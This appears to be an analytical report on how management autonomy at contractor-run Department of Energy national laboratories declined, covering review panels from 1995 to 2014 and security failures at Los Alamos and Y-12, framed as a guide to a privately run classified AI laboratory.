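# How contractors lost management autonomy at the US Department of Energy's national laboratories, and what that predicts for a privately managed classified AI laboratory

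## How contractor operation of the national laboratories is meant to work

The United States Department of Energy has 17 national laboratories. Three of them (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) design and maintain the country's nuclear weapons. Others run particle accelerators and x-ray light sources, or work on nuclear power, wind and solar energy. In fiscal 2014 the laboratories employed over 55,000 people on a total budget of $14.3 billion. The government owns all 17 and runs one with its own employees. Universities, companies and nonprofits run the other 16 under contract. Under this arrangement, the government is meant to decide what work to do and the contractor how to do it. Review panels later found that this division had broken down. Their findings also bear on how much freedom a private firm would keep if it ran a classified AI laboratory for the government on similar terms.

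### From Los Alamos to sixteen laboratories

Contractor operation dates from the Manhattan Project, the wartime program to build the atomic bomb. Physics Today's *Can a trusting relationship between DOE and its labs be restored?* (2017) traces it to the War Department and the University of California, which operated the laboratory at Los Alamos. According to the Department of Energy's *DOE Management and Operating Contracts Guide* (2025), neither the scientists who understood the physics nor the engineers who could manufacture a bomb were federal employees, so the Army Corps of Engineers acted as project manager and relied on universities for the science and on industry for engineering and construction. The University of California already had such scientists at its Berkeley laboratory, which dates from 1931 and is now also a national laboratory.

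Congress kept contractor operation after the war. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), and gave the wartime contracts a legal basis. The Senate committee behind the bill wanted both a government monopoly on making fissionable material and the skill of American industry, and contracts to manage government-owned plants provided both.

In a 1951 report to Congress, the AEC compared its dealings with contractors to those between an industrial company and its branch offices, and set out four principles. The contractor accepts that the AEC is legally responsible for the atomic energy program. The AEC accepts that the contractor is an established organization with proven technical and administrative ability. The AEC has full access to information about the work, and as much control and supervision as it "may find necessary." The contractor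 uses its own initiative and ingenuity "to the fullest extent compatible with the law." The last two principles are in tension, and the AEC did not define the boundary between them. The original design therefore gave the government an open-ended right to supervise from the start.

The Department of Energy inherited these contracts in 1977 through a short-lived predecessor agency. By then, such contracts had begun to spread to places with no connection to weapons. The predecessor's first new one was for a solar energy institute in Colorado, now the National Renewable Energy Laboratory.

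The National Energy Technology Laboratory is the only one of the 17 whose staff are federal employees. It traces its history to 1910, three decades before the Manhattan Project. It is also unusual because only about 10 percent of its funding supports its own research. The rest goes to outside recipients or to managing programs for the department's Office of Fossil Energy.

### Two legal forms on top of each other

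Each of the 16 contractor-run laboratories has two legal identities under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's general rulebook for buying goods and services.

One is the management and operating contract, or operating contract for short. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 17.6* (2026), this is an agreement by which an outside organization operates, maintains or supports a research, development, production or testing establishment on the government's behalf. The government must own or control the establishment, and the establishment must be "wholly or principally devoted" to major programs of the agency. The head of the agency has to approve the use of the form in writing and cannot delegate the decision. The Department of Energy guide lists the circumstances that justify it:

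- the work needs government facilities;
- the government has to stay close to the contractor on matters such as safety, security and cost;
- the work is largely separate from the contractor's other business;
- the work is long-term, so that staff and projects need protection when one contractor replaces another.

Other agencies with the right statutory authority could use operating contracts. So far none has.

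The other identity is the federally funded research and development center (FFRDC). The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *35.017 Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* describes an organization that meets a special long-term research need that neither the agency's own staff nor ordinary contractors could meet as well. (The 2025 overhaul moves these rules to subpart 35.4 of the regulation's *Part 35* (2025).) A university, a nonprofit or an industrial firm may operate one, provided the center is autonomous or a separate unit of its parent. The center gets more access to government and supplier data than an ordinary contractor would, including access to other companies' proprietary information. In exchange, it must act in the public interest with objectivity and independence, avoid conflicts of interest, and disclose its affairs fully to its sponsoring agency. The government does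 not intend it to use this access to compete with private firms.

An operating contract and FFRDC status can each exist without the other. The department has used an operating contract for the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, which stores oil and does little or no research. Ten other agencies sponsor a total of 26 FFRDCs without operating contracts, including NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. At a national laboratory, the operating contract determines who runs the government's site and how the money flows. With that contract alone, the laboratory would be a government plant under outside management. FFRDC status adds the long relationship, the privileged access, and the duty to give disinterested advice, and it does not itself require a government site.

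### "What" and "how"

The standard statement of the division of labor is in *Executive Report* (Glauthier, Cohon and colleagues, 2015), the first volume of the final report of a congressionally mandated commission on the laboratories (the 2015 Commission). The government sets the "what" of strategy and programs, and the contractor and its laboratory determine "how" to meet the scientific and technical challenges and carry out the programs. The department directs, funds and oversees the laboratory, but the commissioners distinguished direction from management.

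The National Academies' *Governance and Management of the Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2020), a study of the weapons laboratories and plants, adds that the government also sets the "when," and that the laboratories help to define the "what," because an agency that pays for unbiased experts should ask them what is worth doing. In the study's example, federal managers want Los Alamos to be able to produce plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear weapons, and have given the team there clear latitude to work out how to establish that capability.

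Supporters claim three advantages for the arrangement. The first is that contractors hire their own employees outside the civil service, so the government can draw on specialists who, as the National Academies put it, might not otherwise become federal employees. The department counts roughly 100,000 employees of its operating contractors and about 14,000 of its own. Contractors' hiring and pay are still subject to some federal oversight. The department reviews executive compensation at the laboratories and oversees the contractors' pension and retiree medical plans.

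According to Glauthier and colleagues, contractors also let the government shift resources quickly to new areas of research as national needs change. The FFRDC rules similarly ask for a long-term relationship that gives the sponsor a quick response when it needs one.

A contractor is also supposed to bring its management strengths to the laboratory, such as a company's skill at running large projects or a university's skill at attracting researchers. This benefit depends heavily on how well the contractor's experience matches the laboratory's work. The National Academies panel visited a laboratory and a production plant that had the same corporate parent, whose own business was production. The parent's practices worked very well at the plant but much less well at the laboratory, and the parent had no substantial research laboratories of its own to learn from.

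### How money and authority reach the laboratory

Money and instructions pass through several hands before a scientist can spend anything.

1. Congress appropriates funds and divides them into control levels, and then into programs, projects and activities. The department can move limited sums between control levels on its own. Beyond the limit it has to ask Congress.
2. A program office at headquarters, such as the Office of Science, divides each activity further into budget and reporting codes. The department then assigns work to the laboratory through a formal work authorization.
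3. The site office, a federal office located at the laboratory, administers the contract and oversees the contractor. (At the weapons laboratories its name is the field office.) It includes the contracting officer, who has the final word on many questions about how the site operates.
4. The laboratory does the work and pays its bills from a special bank account. The Treasury covers overnight the checks that the contractor writes during the day.
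5. Once a year the contractor reconciles its accounts with the department in a statement of costs incurred and claimed.

Other federal agencies can buy work from a laboratory too, but only as the operating contract allows.

The government reimburses the contractor's allowable costs and pays it a fee on top as its reward. According to Glauthier and colleagues, the fee also compensates the contractor for risk and covers things the government will not reimburse, such as scholarships, community contributions and gaps in salary. The Department of Energy's current rules, *Subpart 970.15—Contracting by Negotiation* (2024), allow several kinds of fee. A fixed fee is agreed in advance, does not vary with a yearly rating and needs special approval. A base fee is the guaranteed portion of a fee that otherwise depends on performance, and it is usually zero. The performance portion can consist of an incentive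 fee, which the contractor earns by meeting objective measures, or an award fee, which depends on the government's judgment of the contractor's work. The rules prefer objective measures where they are feasible, but in research they often are not.

Before each year begins, the contracting officer and the contractor negotiate the goals and the maximum fee. If they cannot agree, the contracting officer sets both alone. The criteria usually go into a yearly performance evaluation and measurement plan. Unearned award fee does not carry over to the next award cycle.

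A formula sets the maximum fee. The contracting officer estimates the year's allowable costs, leaving out items such as buildings and part of the subcontracts, and looks up that base in a schedule for the type of work. The officer then multiplies the result by a factor for the kind of facility and by a percentage, at most 100, for difficulty and risk. For a laboratory with a research base of $500 million, the schedule gives $7.17 million. The factor for research at a department laboratory is 1.5, so the most the contractor could earn is about $10.8 million, or a little over 2 percent of the base. For fixed-fee work the factor is 1.0 and the ceiling stays at $7.17 million, so a contractor that wants certainty gives up a third of the possible fee.

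If the contractor fails to meet its obligations on safety, health, the environment or classified information, the contracting officer can reduce any type of fee, even a fixed one, with the agreement of the responsible program official.

### Rules and oversight

The contract also binds the contractor to the department's orders, through a clause on laws, regulations and directives. Directives are the department's policies, orders, notices, manuals and guides, and orders are the main binding kind. In principle, the parties can therefore change which orders apply to a laboratory by changing the contract.

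Federal staff can check compliance in two ways. One is transactional oversight, in which they approve and inspect individual actions and procedures, such as a purchase or a trip to a conference. It often involves data calls, which are federal requests that a laboratory compile and submit information. The other is to judge results and rely on the contractor to police its own operations. For this the department has introduced the contractor assurance system, a set of metrics and self-assessments that a laboratory uses to show that it meets requirements and manages its risks. Federal overseers approve the system, verify that it works, and have access to the same data as the laboratory. They keep direct assessments mainly for high-risk operations. Some site offices have halved their staff this way. However, a site office will not rely on a laboratory's metrics if it does not trust the people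 who work there.

### Who is in charge of a laboratory

A Secretary of Energy Advisory Board task force counted six groups with managing roles in June 2015, in a list that Glauthier and colleagues reproduce:

- the laboratory director and the director's leadership team;
- the program offices at headquarters that sponsor the work;
- the site offices;
- the service centers, which keep specialists such as real estate lawyers whom no single site needs full time;
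- the operational oversight offices, such as the one that assesses safety and security for the Secretary of Energy;
- the contractor.

Four of the six are federal. Congress and the auditors are not on the list, although both take an interest.

This section treats the director's team and the contractor separately because the laboratory is an institution with a site, staff and research, while the contractor is the organization that holds the contract to operate it. Many contractors have one or more parent organizations, since the department generally wants a subsidiary dedicated to the one site, with a performance guarantee from the parent. A separate subsidiary makes it easier to share sensitive information and manage conflicts of interest. Some laboratories are run without a separate subsidiary. Stanford University, for example, holds the contract for SLAC, the accelerator laboratory in California,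 in its own name.

Sandia shows why the distinction matters. Sandia Corporation, a Lockheed Martin subsidiary, held the contract until the government awarded it to a group led by Honeywell in December 2016. The new group took over the following spring. The workforce at such a site stays when the contractor changes, so a new parent mostly supplies senior managers and a way of doing things. Glauthier and colleagues complain that the contracts do little to involve the parent beyond that.

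The Office of Science oversees ten of the laboratories, which do mainly unclassified research in fields such as physics, materials and biology. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous part of the department, oversees the three weapons laboratories and the plants that make weapons components. Four more laboratories, including the government-run one, belong to other program offices. In fiscal 2014, the three weapons laboratories together had about 26,000 staff and $6.4 billion in funding, compared with about 23,000 staff and $5.4 billion for the ten Office of Science laboratories. The weapons laboratories' work is often classified and sometimes involves nuclear material, and Physics Today reported that they are subject to more departmental orders than any of the other laboratories.

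## What review panels found between 1995 and 2014

Federal checks on the national laboratories were multiplying before the first of these panels met. In their 2020 study of the weapons complex, the National Academies date this increase to the early 1990s, when the department's laboratories and weapons plants came under intense scrutiny over their compliance with laws and policies on the environment, health, safety, security and contracting. The investigation was long and well publicized, and it coincided with the end of the Cold War, when people were questioning the purpose of the weapons complex. According to the National Academies, staff began to put regulatory compliance ahead of the national security mission, morale fell, and managers started avoiding risks instead of weighing them.

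The scrutiny was justified, because the department faced an enormous cleanup of radioactive and hazardous waste at its former weapons production sites and its laboratories. But some evidence suggests that the extra effort did little to improve safety. The Secretary of Energy Advisory Board's *Alternative Futures for the Department of Energy National Laboratories* (1995) cites a study of 13 laboratories, where spending on environment, safety and health doubled between 1985 and 1990 and staffing for it rose by half. Lost work days, radiation exposure and similar indicators stayed level or got worse. This evidence is weak, since more safety staff may simply have recorded more accidents. Spending had doubled before the 1990s began, so the compliance campaign probably sped up a change that was already under way.

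### The Galvin task force and its corporation

A task force led by Robert Galvin of Motorola wrote the 1995 report. Secretary of Energy Hazel O'Leary commissioned it, according to *Galvin Task Force releases findings on DOE's national laboratories* (Yarris, 1995). The task force's 23 members, most of whom had no long association with the department, spent ten months studying ten of the laboratories. They worked from the bottom up, inviting people inside the system to describe it, and printed about forty of the resulting anecdotes and figures in an appendix.

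Their main finding was that contractor operation had become government operation in all but name. By their account, Congress prescribed in detail what the laboratories should do and pressed the department to account for it. The department, afraid of seeming inattentive, prescribed more than Congress had asked for. Each laboratory then hired or reassigned people to respond, which moved money from research to paperwork.

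After one contractor employee had a car accident, the department made everyone who drove on laboratory business take defensive driving lessons. A laboratory that wanted to outsource its cafeteria had to write a complete workforce restructuring plan for 22 cafeteria workers. The orders that applied to some of the larger laboratories contained about 30,000 individual requirements, and each laboratory went through 200 to 400 oversight reviews a year. Senior audit officials told the task force that they had to concentrate on processes because the laboratories had little demonstrated product to judge.

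This evidence is more reliable on what laboratory staff resented than on what oversight cost or prevented, because the complaints came from the people being inspected. The task force's forecast that reform would make the laboratories 20 to 50 percent more effective has a similar weakness. It was based partly on figures that laboratory staff called out when asked, which ranged from 10 to 50 percent, and partly on a rule of thumb from private industry.

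The task force expected very little from fine-tuning and proposed to change who governs the laboratories. Its outline ran as follows:

- One or more new not-for-profit corporations would run the laboratories. The President would appoint a board of trustees, mostly scientists, engineers and senior industrial executives, and the board would choose the chief executive.
- Congress would provide money in a few broad blocks, such as energy and basic research, for several years at a time. The total would decline over five years.
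- The department would become a customer. It would buy results, and raise or cut funding according to how satisfied it was.
- Conventional outside auditors and the regulators that oversee any American corporation would take over from the department's own inspectors. The department's field offices might have nothing left to do.
- The corporation could lease the government's facilities or own them outright, and it could still hire contractors to help with management.

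The task force's model was the commercial customer, who does not tell suppliers how to work and, in its view, rarely audits them. But a commercial customer can usually inspect the product and buy elsewhere. The auditors had just explained that they could not see the product, and the task force agreed that research needs mostly qualitative evaluation over a long period. The corporation would also have depended on Congress for most of its money, and the task force warned that micromanagement could gradually return unless the legislation guarded against it.

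Its members could not agree on whether to include the weapons laboratories in the plan, because weapons design needs strict controls. So the reform might not have covered the laboratories with the most sensitive work.

An appendix set out what to do if the government insisted on keeping contractor operation. The department would stop approving individual transactions and the laboratories' internal procedures, base its audits on serious risks, hand safety regulation to outside agencies, and give each laboratory a single contracting office with limited authority. The task force predicted that without such a complete revision, the government would inevitably close or sell off the laboratories. That prediction was wrong. The laboratories were still operating two decades later, although the complaints had continued.

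O'Leary welcomed the report but called the governance proposal unprecedented and asked for further study. The proposed corporation was never created, and the operating contracts remained in place. In December 1994, the department had announced its own reforms and a move to performance-based contracts. The task force supported the aim of these changes but doubted they would work. It noted that the contract reform was also meant to make contractors more accountable for fines and penalties, and that more controls on overtime and pension costs were planned.

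### NNSA as a structural remedy

Congress made the next big structural change. Worries about the management of the weapons programs grew during the late 1990s, and security scandals and allegations of espionage pushed Congress to act. In the defense authorization act for fiscal 2000, it put the weapons laboratories under a new "separately organized" agency inside the department, NNSA, whereas the Galvin task force had wanted to move laboratories away from the government.

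This change reorganized the federal offices above the contractors, but contractors still ran the laboratories. It could have helped them if a smaller agency with one mission had given fewer, clearer instructions. But Congress acted largely out of alarm about security, and an agency created for that reason has little incentive to check its contractors less.

The Commission to Review the Effectiveness of the National Energy Laboratories concluded in its *Interim Report of the Commission* (2015) that creating NNSA had done little about the failings in program management and security that earlier studies had identified. It drew the lesson that legislation is a blunt instrument whose results depend on how people implement it.

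### The 2013 public-administration review

*Positioning DOE's Labs for the Future* (2013), by the National Academy of Public Administration, reports on a review that the congressional appropriations committees ordered to address two opposing complaints. Committee staff were unhappy that contractors had collected almost their entire award fee on major projects where the staff thought they had not delivered, though most of these turned out not to be laboratory projects. The laboratory directors had given the Secretary of Energy a list of 20 policies and practices they considered burdensome and unnecessary, such as some approvals and reporting requirements.

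A six-member panel oversaw the work. Its staff interviewed officials at headquarters, nine laboratories and those laboratories' site offices. They also compared the department with the sponsors of six other FFRDCs, including NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and the Defense Department's Lincoln Laboratory. This let the panel compare similar institutions under different federal sponsors, which the Galvin task force had been unable to do.

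The panel was much less critical than Galvin. It found that the laboratories were mostly doing their work successfully and that the yearly evaluations mostly measured the right things. It agreed that federal oversight of operations had been heavily transactional. But nearly all the operating contracts now required a contractor assurance system, and the department was trying to shift its oversight onto these systems. The panel supported the shift but urged caution because some systems were much more mature than others. Federal staff would also need different skills to analyze a contractor's data than to approve its purchases.

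The panel proposed no new governing body. It wanted the program offices to keep "owning" their laboratories, and it asked the Deputy Secretary to lead a change of culture because it thought new directives and a few meetings would not be enough. It also recommended replacing award fees with small fixed fees and creating a two-year outside commission on the future of the laboratories as a group.

The handling of the directors' list of 20 complaints illustrates how hard this kind of reform is to measure. By January 2013, the department and the directors' council counted all but one as resolved, the exception being a complaint about the system for distributing funds. Yet some laboratory officials were dissatisfied, because in some cases the resolution had been to take no action, and some of the burdensome requirements were still in force.

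Congress did set up an outside commission, the 2015 Commission, a year later in January 2014. The timing suggests a link, although Congress gave the commission a broader brief and at first only about a year to finish.

### The Augustine-Mies panel

By then Congress had ordered a separate study of the weapons complex through the defense authorization act for fiscal 2013, which created a 12-member panel under Norman Augustine, a former chief executive of Lockheed Martin, and Richard Mies, a retired admiral. The legislators behind the act had already declared that the status quo was not working. The panel reviewed thousands of pages of earlier studies, visited sites, heard dozens of expert witnesses, and compared NNSA with successful high-technology organizations in business and government.

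The co-chairs presented their findings in March 2014, five months into the work, at a hearing that the House Armed Services Committee published as *Interim Report of the Advisory Panel* (2015). The nuclear deterrent was sound for now, they said, but the way the government ran the enterprise put it at risk in the longer term. They named five systemic disorders:

- national leaders had lost focus on nuclear weapons since the end of the Cold War;
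- the arrangement between NNSA and the department was flawed;
- both organizations lacked sound management practices;
- NNSA's relationship with its contractors was dysfunctional;
- NNSA collaborated unevenly with its customers, chiefly the Defense Department.

Mies described the government's relationship with contractors as a trusted partnership that had decayed over two decades into an adversarial one. He attributed the decline to confusion over who was accountable for risk, fees and contracts that invited detailed compliance checks, and small budget categories and separate reporting lines that made programs harder to manage and reduced trust. He also blamed the fact that too many people inside the government could stop essential work, and that others often overruled those responsible for getting it done.

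Augustine said that the NNSA "experiment" had failed as implemented. Mies said the semi-autonomous arrangement had produced redundant offices, confused authority and weak accountability. NNSA had its own staff to set policy and oversee the contractors, but the department's policy and oversight offices also had a say, so a contractor could end up answering to both.

It is less clear whether the panel blamed the design or the way officials carried it out. In March 2014, Mies called semi-autonomy "fundamentally flawed." The final report followed in November, and the 2015 Commission's summary of it lists "inadequate implementation" of the law that created NNSA. The difference matters to anyone considering the same arrangement, because if the design was at fault, better managers would not have saved it. Augustine leaned toward blaming the implementation when he told the committee that the fundamental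 problems were more cultural than organizational, and that reorganizing was the easy part.

The co-chairs praised Naval Reactors, the NNSA organization responsible for ship and submarine propulsion, and Mies said relations with the contractor had improved at the Kansas City weapons plant. Neither is a research laboratory, but they show that good performance was possible within NNSA as it stood.

The final report made 19 recommendations, some of which needed new legislation. This time Congress required follow-up. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2016 told the department to write an implementation plan and ordered a four-and-a-half-year study to track it, according to the National Academies' *Report 2 on Tracking and Assessing Governance and Management Reform* (2018). The reviewers were at first impressed by the personal involvement of the Secretary and the NNSA Administrator, but they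 found that NNSA had not defined success and had no measures of change. NNSA was also slow to set out who was responsible for what. It did not release a new description until 2016, and a working group then had to settle the details.

By 2020 the National Academies judged that the relationship was clearly no longer dysfunctional. The improvement was strongest among senior managers. NNSA had tried to limit unauthorized data calls, but few contractor staff noticed a lighter burden, and some bench scientists still did not know whose approval they needed for particular actions.

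### Comparing the remedies

Each remedy was based on a different diagnosis. The Galvin task force thought a government that owns laboratories will always end up running them, so it wanted to end federal ownership. Congress in 1999 thought the weapons laboratories had the wrong federal overseer. The National Academy of Public Administration thought the existing overseers could learn to work differently.

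Nobody tried the corporation, but that isn't evidence about whether it would have worked. Congress did try the new agency, and the panel that examined it most closely called it a failure. Better practice within the existing structure is the only one of the three with documented improvement, though the improvement was modest and came with unusually close attention from top officials. The 2015 Commission also noted that the severity of the problem varied widely with the sponsoring office and the people at the site office. This suggests that the legal structure isn't the whole explanation, because laboratories with the same kind of contract had different experiences.

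The panels also disagreed about what a healthy relationship would be. Galvin wanted the department to behave like a customer, while Mies complained of an "arm's length customer-to-contractor" relationship. Galvin meant a customer that would pay for results and leave the supplier alone, whereas the one Mies described inspected everything. The disagreement is still real, because a contractor that won its freedom by becoming an ordinary supplier might lose the FFRDC's role as a disinterested adviser.

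Issues in Science and Technology's *Fixing the National Laboratory System* describes "a mountain of incompatible recommendations" in the years after Galvin. That fits the record better than the common impression that every panel said the same thing. The panels agreed on what was wrong but not on how to fix it, so a Secretary who wanted to follow their advice still had to choose among their proposals.

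### Why the same findings recurred

The 2015 Commission counted over 50 reports in 40 years that described shortcomings in the relationship. These were not all independent observations, because the panels read one another's work and shared members. Victoria Tschinkel sat on both the Galvin task force and the 2013 panel, and Augustine went from the 2014 panel to the 2015 Commission. The overlap can't explain all of the repetition, though, because the laboratory directors who drew up the list of 20 complaints were describing their own working conditions.

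In its interim report, the 2015 Commission gave several reasons why so little had changed. The department could not fix many of the problems alone, and Congress and the public did not understand what the laboratories were for. Improvements made under one secretary were lost when that secretary left. No permanent body checked whether anyone had carried out the recommendations.

Outside institutions explain some of the findings much better than others. Fixing fragmented budgets requires action by Congress and the White House budget office as well as the department, and outside agencies conduct many of the audits. But the department writes its own orders, which panels had been complaining about since 1995. The commissioners listed the department as the only body that had to act on the orders, with an outside nuclear safety board as an important interested party.

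Lack of follow-up is a more plausible explanation. Relations at the weapons laboratories improved in the years when Congress had someone tracking the reforms. But the Secretary and the Administrator were paying close attention in the same period, so it is hard to say how much the tracking contributed.

Recommendations also seem to have fared better when one office could carry them out by itself. The commissioners credit a 2003 panel on competition for laboratory contracts with helping to bring about the better evaluations that the Office of Science began to adopt in 2004. The department had earlier tried to coordinate the laboratories across its program offices. Shortly before the Galvin report, however, GAO, the audit agency of Congress, found that the department had not put the change into effect and that the existing coordinating office had no authority to settle disputes among the program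 offices.

Federal staff probably kept adding checks, even though panels repeatedly told them to stop, because Congress made conflicting demands. It asked panels how to free the laboratories from excessive control, but demanded more control whenever something went wrong. The 2013 review's instructions included both demands, and NNSA itself was created in response to a security scandal. An official had little to gain by dropping a check and a lot to lose if that check would have caught the next failure. The same caution spread to the contractors. In 2020, a number of their staff told the National Academies that they still expected to be blamed for any problem, which gave them a reason to avoid risks.

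## Security failures at Los Alamos and Y-12

Four security failures between 1999 and 2012 show how this pressure for more control reached the contractors. Three happened at Los Alamos and the fourth at Y-12, a Tennessee plant that processes and stores uranium for nuclear weapons. Because Y-12 is a production plant rather than a laboratory, its record is weak evidence about how oversight affects research. But NNSA oversees it through the same kind of operating contract, and it is the clearest test of what happens when federal officials rely on a contractor's own reports.

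### The espionage investigation of 1999

In early 1999, the public learned that federal investigators suspected Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist born in Taiwan, of giving nuclear weapons secrets to China. In April, Energy Secretary Bill Richardson confirmed that classified weapons codes at Los Alamos had ended up on an unclassified computer system. Prosecutors never proved that Lee had passed anything to China. In September 2000, he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling national defense information, and prosecutors dropped the other charges.

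President Clinton had meanwhile asked his intelligence advisers to examine security at the weapons laboratories. A panel led by Warren Rudman, a former senator, interviewed more than 100 witnesses in three months. Its report (President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, 1999) described the department as "science at its best and security of secrets at its worst." The panel was more careful about espionage, finding that in most cases the evidence supported plausible inferences about what foreign countries had obtained and how, but not proof, and that the damage might never be known.

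The evidence of careless security was much stronger. In 1986, department inspectors warned that a user at one weapons laboratory could remove the classification from a computer file and move the file to the open part of the system without detection. Richardson confirmed a very similar breach 13 years later. Another inspection found that a weapons laboratory had given clearances for nuclear weapons data to more than 2,000 employees who had no need to see classified information.

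The panel blamed a culture of low regard for security, both at the laboratories and at headquarters. Department officials had disputed and delayed even a February 1998 presidential directive ordering changes in security. But the panel also thought the weapons laboratories reported to "far too many DOE masters" and wanted them to have more autonomy from the rest of the department. It proposed either a semi-autonomous agency, the form Congress chose for NNSA, or a fully independent one like NASA. It expected the attitudes of the people at the laboratories to matter more for security than any law or regulation.

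### The missing hard drives of 2000

On May 7, 2000, two hard drives containing classified weapons information went missing at Los Alamos. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Science and Security at Risk*, they turned up more than a month later in a classified area that investigators had already searched twice. Either the searches were poor or someone had put the drives back.

The article is by the chair of the Commission on Science and Security, which Richardson set up in October 2000 to examine all the department's laboratories. It describes how the department responded to the two Los Alamos cases with security measures that applied to all its sites. The crackdown was most severe at the three weapons laboratories, but the unclassified laboratories, whose security needs were very different, had to follow the measures too. The chair considered many of the measures misguided or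 misapplied, and reported that they damaged morale.

He also thought the reforms had made the department's confused lines of authority much worse. For example, the department now had one counterintelligence program for NNSA and another for everything else. Their officers reported to separate chiefs, which made it harder to put together the scattered information that might expose a spy.

This criticism deserves more weight than the complaints laboratory staff made to the Galvin task force, because the author had spent his career in government working on national security and believed the threat of espionage was real. But he gives no figures for what the measures cost and does not examine whether any of them prevented a breach.

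### The 2004 shutdown

On July 7, 2004, Los Alamos reported two classified computer disks missing. A week later, a laser partially blinded an undergraduate who was not wearing the required eye protection. On July 16, the laboratory's director, Peter Nanos, suspended all work except activities he designated as critical.

According to GAO's *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005), Nanos consulted NNSA and the University of California, which held the operating contract, and NNSA officials agreed with him. The decision to stop work was therefore the contractor's own. Laboratory managers told GAO they were reacting to a trend as well as to the two incidents. The laboratory had recorded 98 reportable safety, security and environmental incidents in the year to June 2004, up from 81 in fiscal 2002.

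Restarting was a different matter, because it needed federal approval for everything except low-risk work. Managers from the laboratory and the site office sorted 384 activities by risk:

- An associate director of the laboratory could restart the 341 low-risk activities, such as administration and unclassified computing, once supervisors had met each employee individually and staff had finished required reading and training.
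- The 25 moderately hazardous activities and the 18 most hazardous ones needed a self-assessment, a review by a board of laboratory and federal officials, and approval from both the director and the manager of the site office.
- Any work with classified disks and removable drives also needed the approval of the Deputy Secretary of Energy, the department's second-highest official.

Almost all the low-risk work had resumed by mid-August, but the shutdown did not officially end until May 27, 2005. The self-assessments identified 430 problems that had to be fixed before work could resume and another 3,047 that could wait.

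SecurityInfoWatch's *Los Alamos Shutdown Costly* reports that an investigation found the missing disks had never existed, and that the laboratory might have learned this quickly if two employees had not falsified an inventory sheet. Nanos said the sheet was signed although no one had taken an inventory. The laboratory fired both employees. It had lost no secrets in this case, but its records were so unreliable that it could not tell a recordkeeping error from a theft.

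After earlier reports of missing items in late 2003, Los Alamos had cut its stock of classified disks and drives from over 80,000 to about 35,000. During the shutdown it destroyed another 15,000 and moved the rest into 20 central libraries, where security specialists counted them every day. Having fewer disks in fewer places addressed the actual weakness by making it easier to tell whether one was missing.

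The exact cost of the shutdown is unknown. Los Alamos estimated $121 million, while NNSA calculated $370 million, which it regarded as an upper limit. Much of the difference comes from how they counted employees who had partly returned to work. GAO gives the example of a hypothetical unit that spends $10,000 a day on labor, 40 percent of it on low-risk work. Once the low-risk work had resumed, Los Alamos would count the remaining $6,000 a day as a cost of the shutdown, while NNSA would count the full $10,000 until all the unit's work had restarted.

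NNSA also allocated $154 million of support costs, such as laboratory management, to the shutdown. Los Alamos left most of these out of its estimate, which would otherwise have been about $155 million. The true cost probably lies between about $155 million and NNSA's upper limit. A better estimate was impossible because employees had no separate accounting code for shutdown work until January 2005.

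Joe Barton, chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, did not want taxpayers to pay for the university's ineptitude, according to *Los Alamos Culture, Management Still a Concern, Witnesses Say*. In April 2005, NNSA notified the university that it intended to refuse $14.3 million of the costs of stopping work. It accepted the rest, which GAO considered reasonable because the contract allowed the laboratory to stop work over serious safety and security concerns.

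### Which sites the 2004 order reached

On July 23, 2004, a week after the shutdown began, the Deputy Secretary ordered every department site that used accountable classified disks and drives to stop working with them until it had counted and secured them all. GAO collected the costs that sites other than Los Alamos reported, which came to $13.2 million. Most of the figures were estimates that GAO could not verify. The sites included these:

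| Site | Type | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Lawrence Livermore | Weapons laboratory | $4,666,000 |
| Y-12 | Weapons plant | $2,812,229 |
| Sandia | Weapons laboratory | $2,649,400 |
| Pantex | Weapons plant | $1,317,068 |
| Pacific Northwest | Office of Science laboratory | $333,000 |
| Idaho | Nuclear energy laboratory | $165,276 |
| Argonne | Office of Science laboratory | $36,425 |
| Oak Ridge | Office of Science laboratory | $23,000 |
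| Brookhaven | Office of Science laboratory | $11,255 |

NNSA's sites accounted for about 93 percent of the total. This order was much better targeted than the measures of 2000, because it applied to one kind of object and placed very little burden on the mainly unclassified laboratories.

The shutdown at Los Alamos also disrupted production at Sandia, though no order required this. Sandia builds neutron generators, a weapon component with a limited life, using a part from Los Alamos. Los Alamos could not ship that part until April 2005. Sandia used up its 60-day stock and then failed to build 300 planned generators, at a cost its officials put at $75,000 each.

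### The Y-12 break-in

In the early morning of July 28, 2012, an 82-year-old nun and two other antiwar activists cut through three fences at Y-12 and defaced the building where the plant stores its highly enriched uranium, but did not get inside (Liang 2012, *Security Snafu*). Y-12 planned to spend about $150 million on security that year and had a reputation as one of the most secure sites in the country.

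A month later, the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach* (2012) described failures by guards, equipment and managers. One guard did not notice the intruders cutting the fences, although the camera the guard was using showed them. Others heard hammering on the outside wall and assumed it was maintenance work. The first officer to arrive told investigators that he had not noticed the intruders until they approached his vehicle and surrendered.

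A fixed camera covering the intruders' entry point had been out of service for about six months. Y-12 did not classify its cameras as critical equipment, so the contractor could postpone repairs. A critical rating might not have helped much, because although the department required work on critical equipment to begin within 24 hours, NNSA's own policy set no deadline. A senior contractor official claimed that the limit was five to ten days, but later admitted that this was only a goal. Routine tests checked only whether a device was sending a signal, so nobody knew that one device had lost a feature that would probably have revealed the intruders as soon as they entered the security zone.

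NNSA's managers had little idea that anything was wrong. The site office sent headquarters quarterly reports that positively assessed the plant's security systems and guards. According to senior NNSA officials, those reports were based on the contractors' self-assessments, and NNSA then used the reports to give the contractors high ratings. After two layers of federal paperwork, the self-assessments looked like independent confirmation to senior managers.

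But the federal staff at the plant had better information than this. They and the contractor both received a daily list of broken equipment, and neither worked out what the failures meant taken together.

When investigators asked why they had not acted on the repair backlog, federal officials blamed the contractor assurance system. They believed they could no longer intervene once the contractor had identified a fault and put a substitute in place, such as sending a guard to check an area when its camera was broken. One official had been told to concentrate on whether the contractors accomplished the mission and not to evaluate "how" they conducted business. This instruction applied the division between "what" and "how" literally, at a site where the condition of a camera could matter as much as the production schedule.

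These officials had an obvious interest in blaming the system. The Inspector General recommended that NNSA clarify the site office's authority. This suggests that the limits on intervention were unclear, but it isn't evidence that a rule prohibited officials from demanding repairs.

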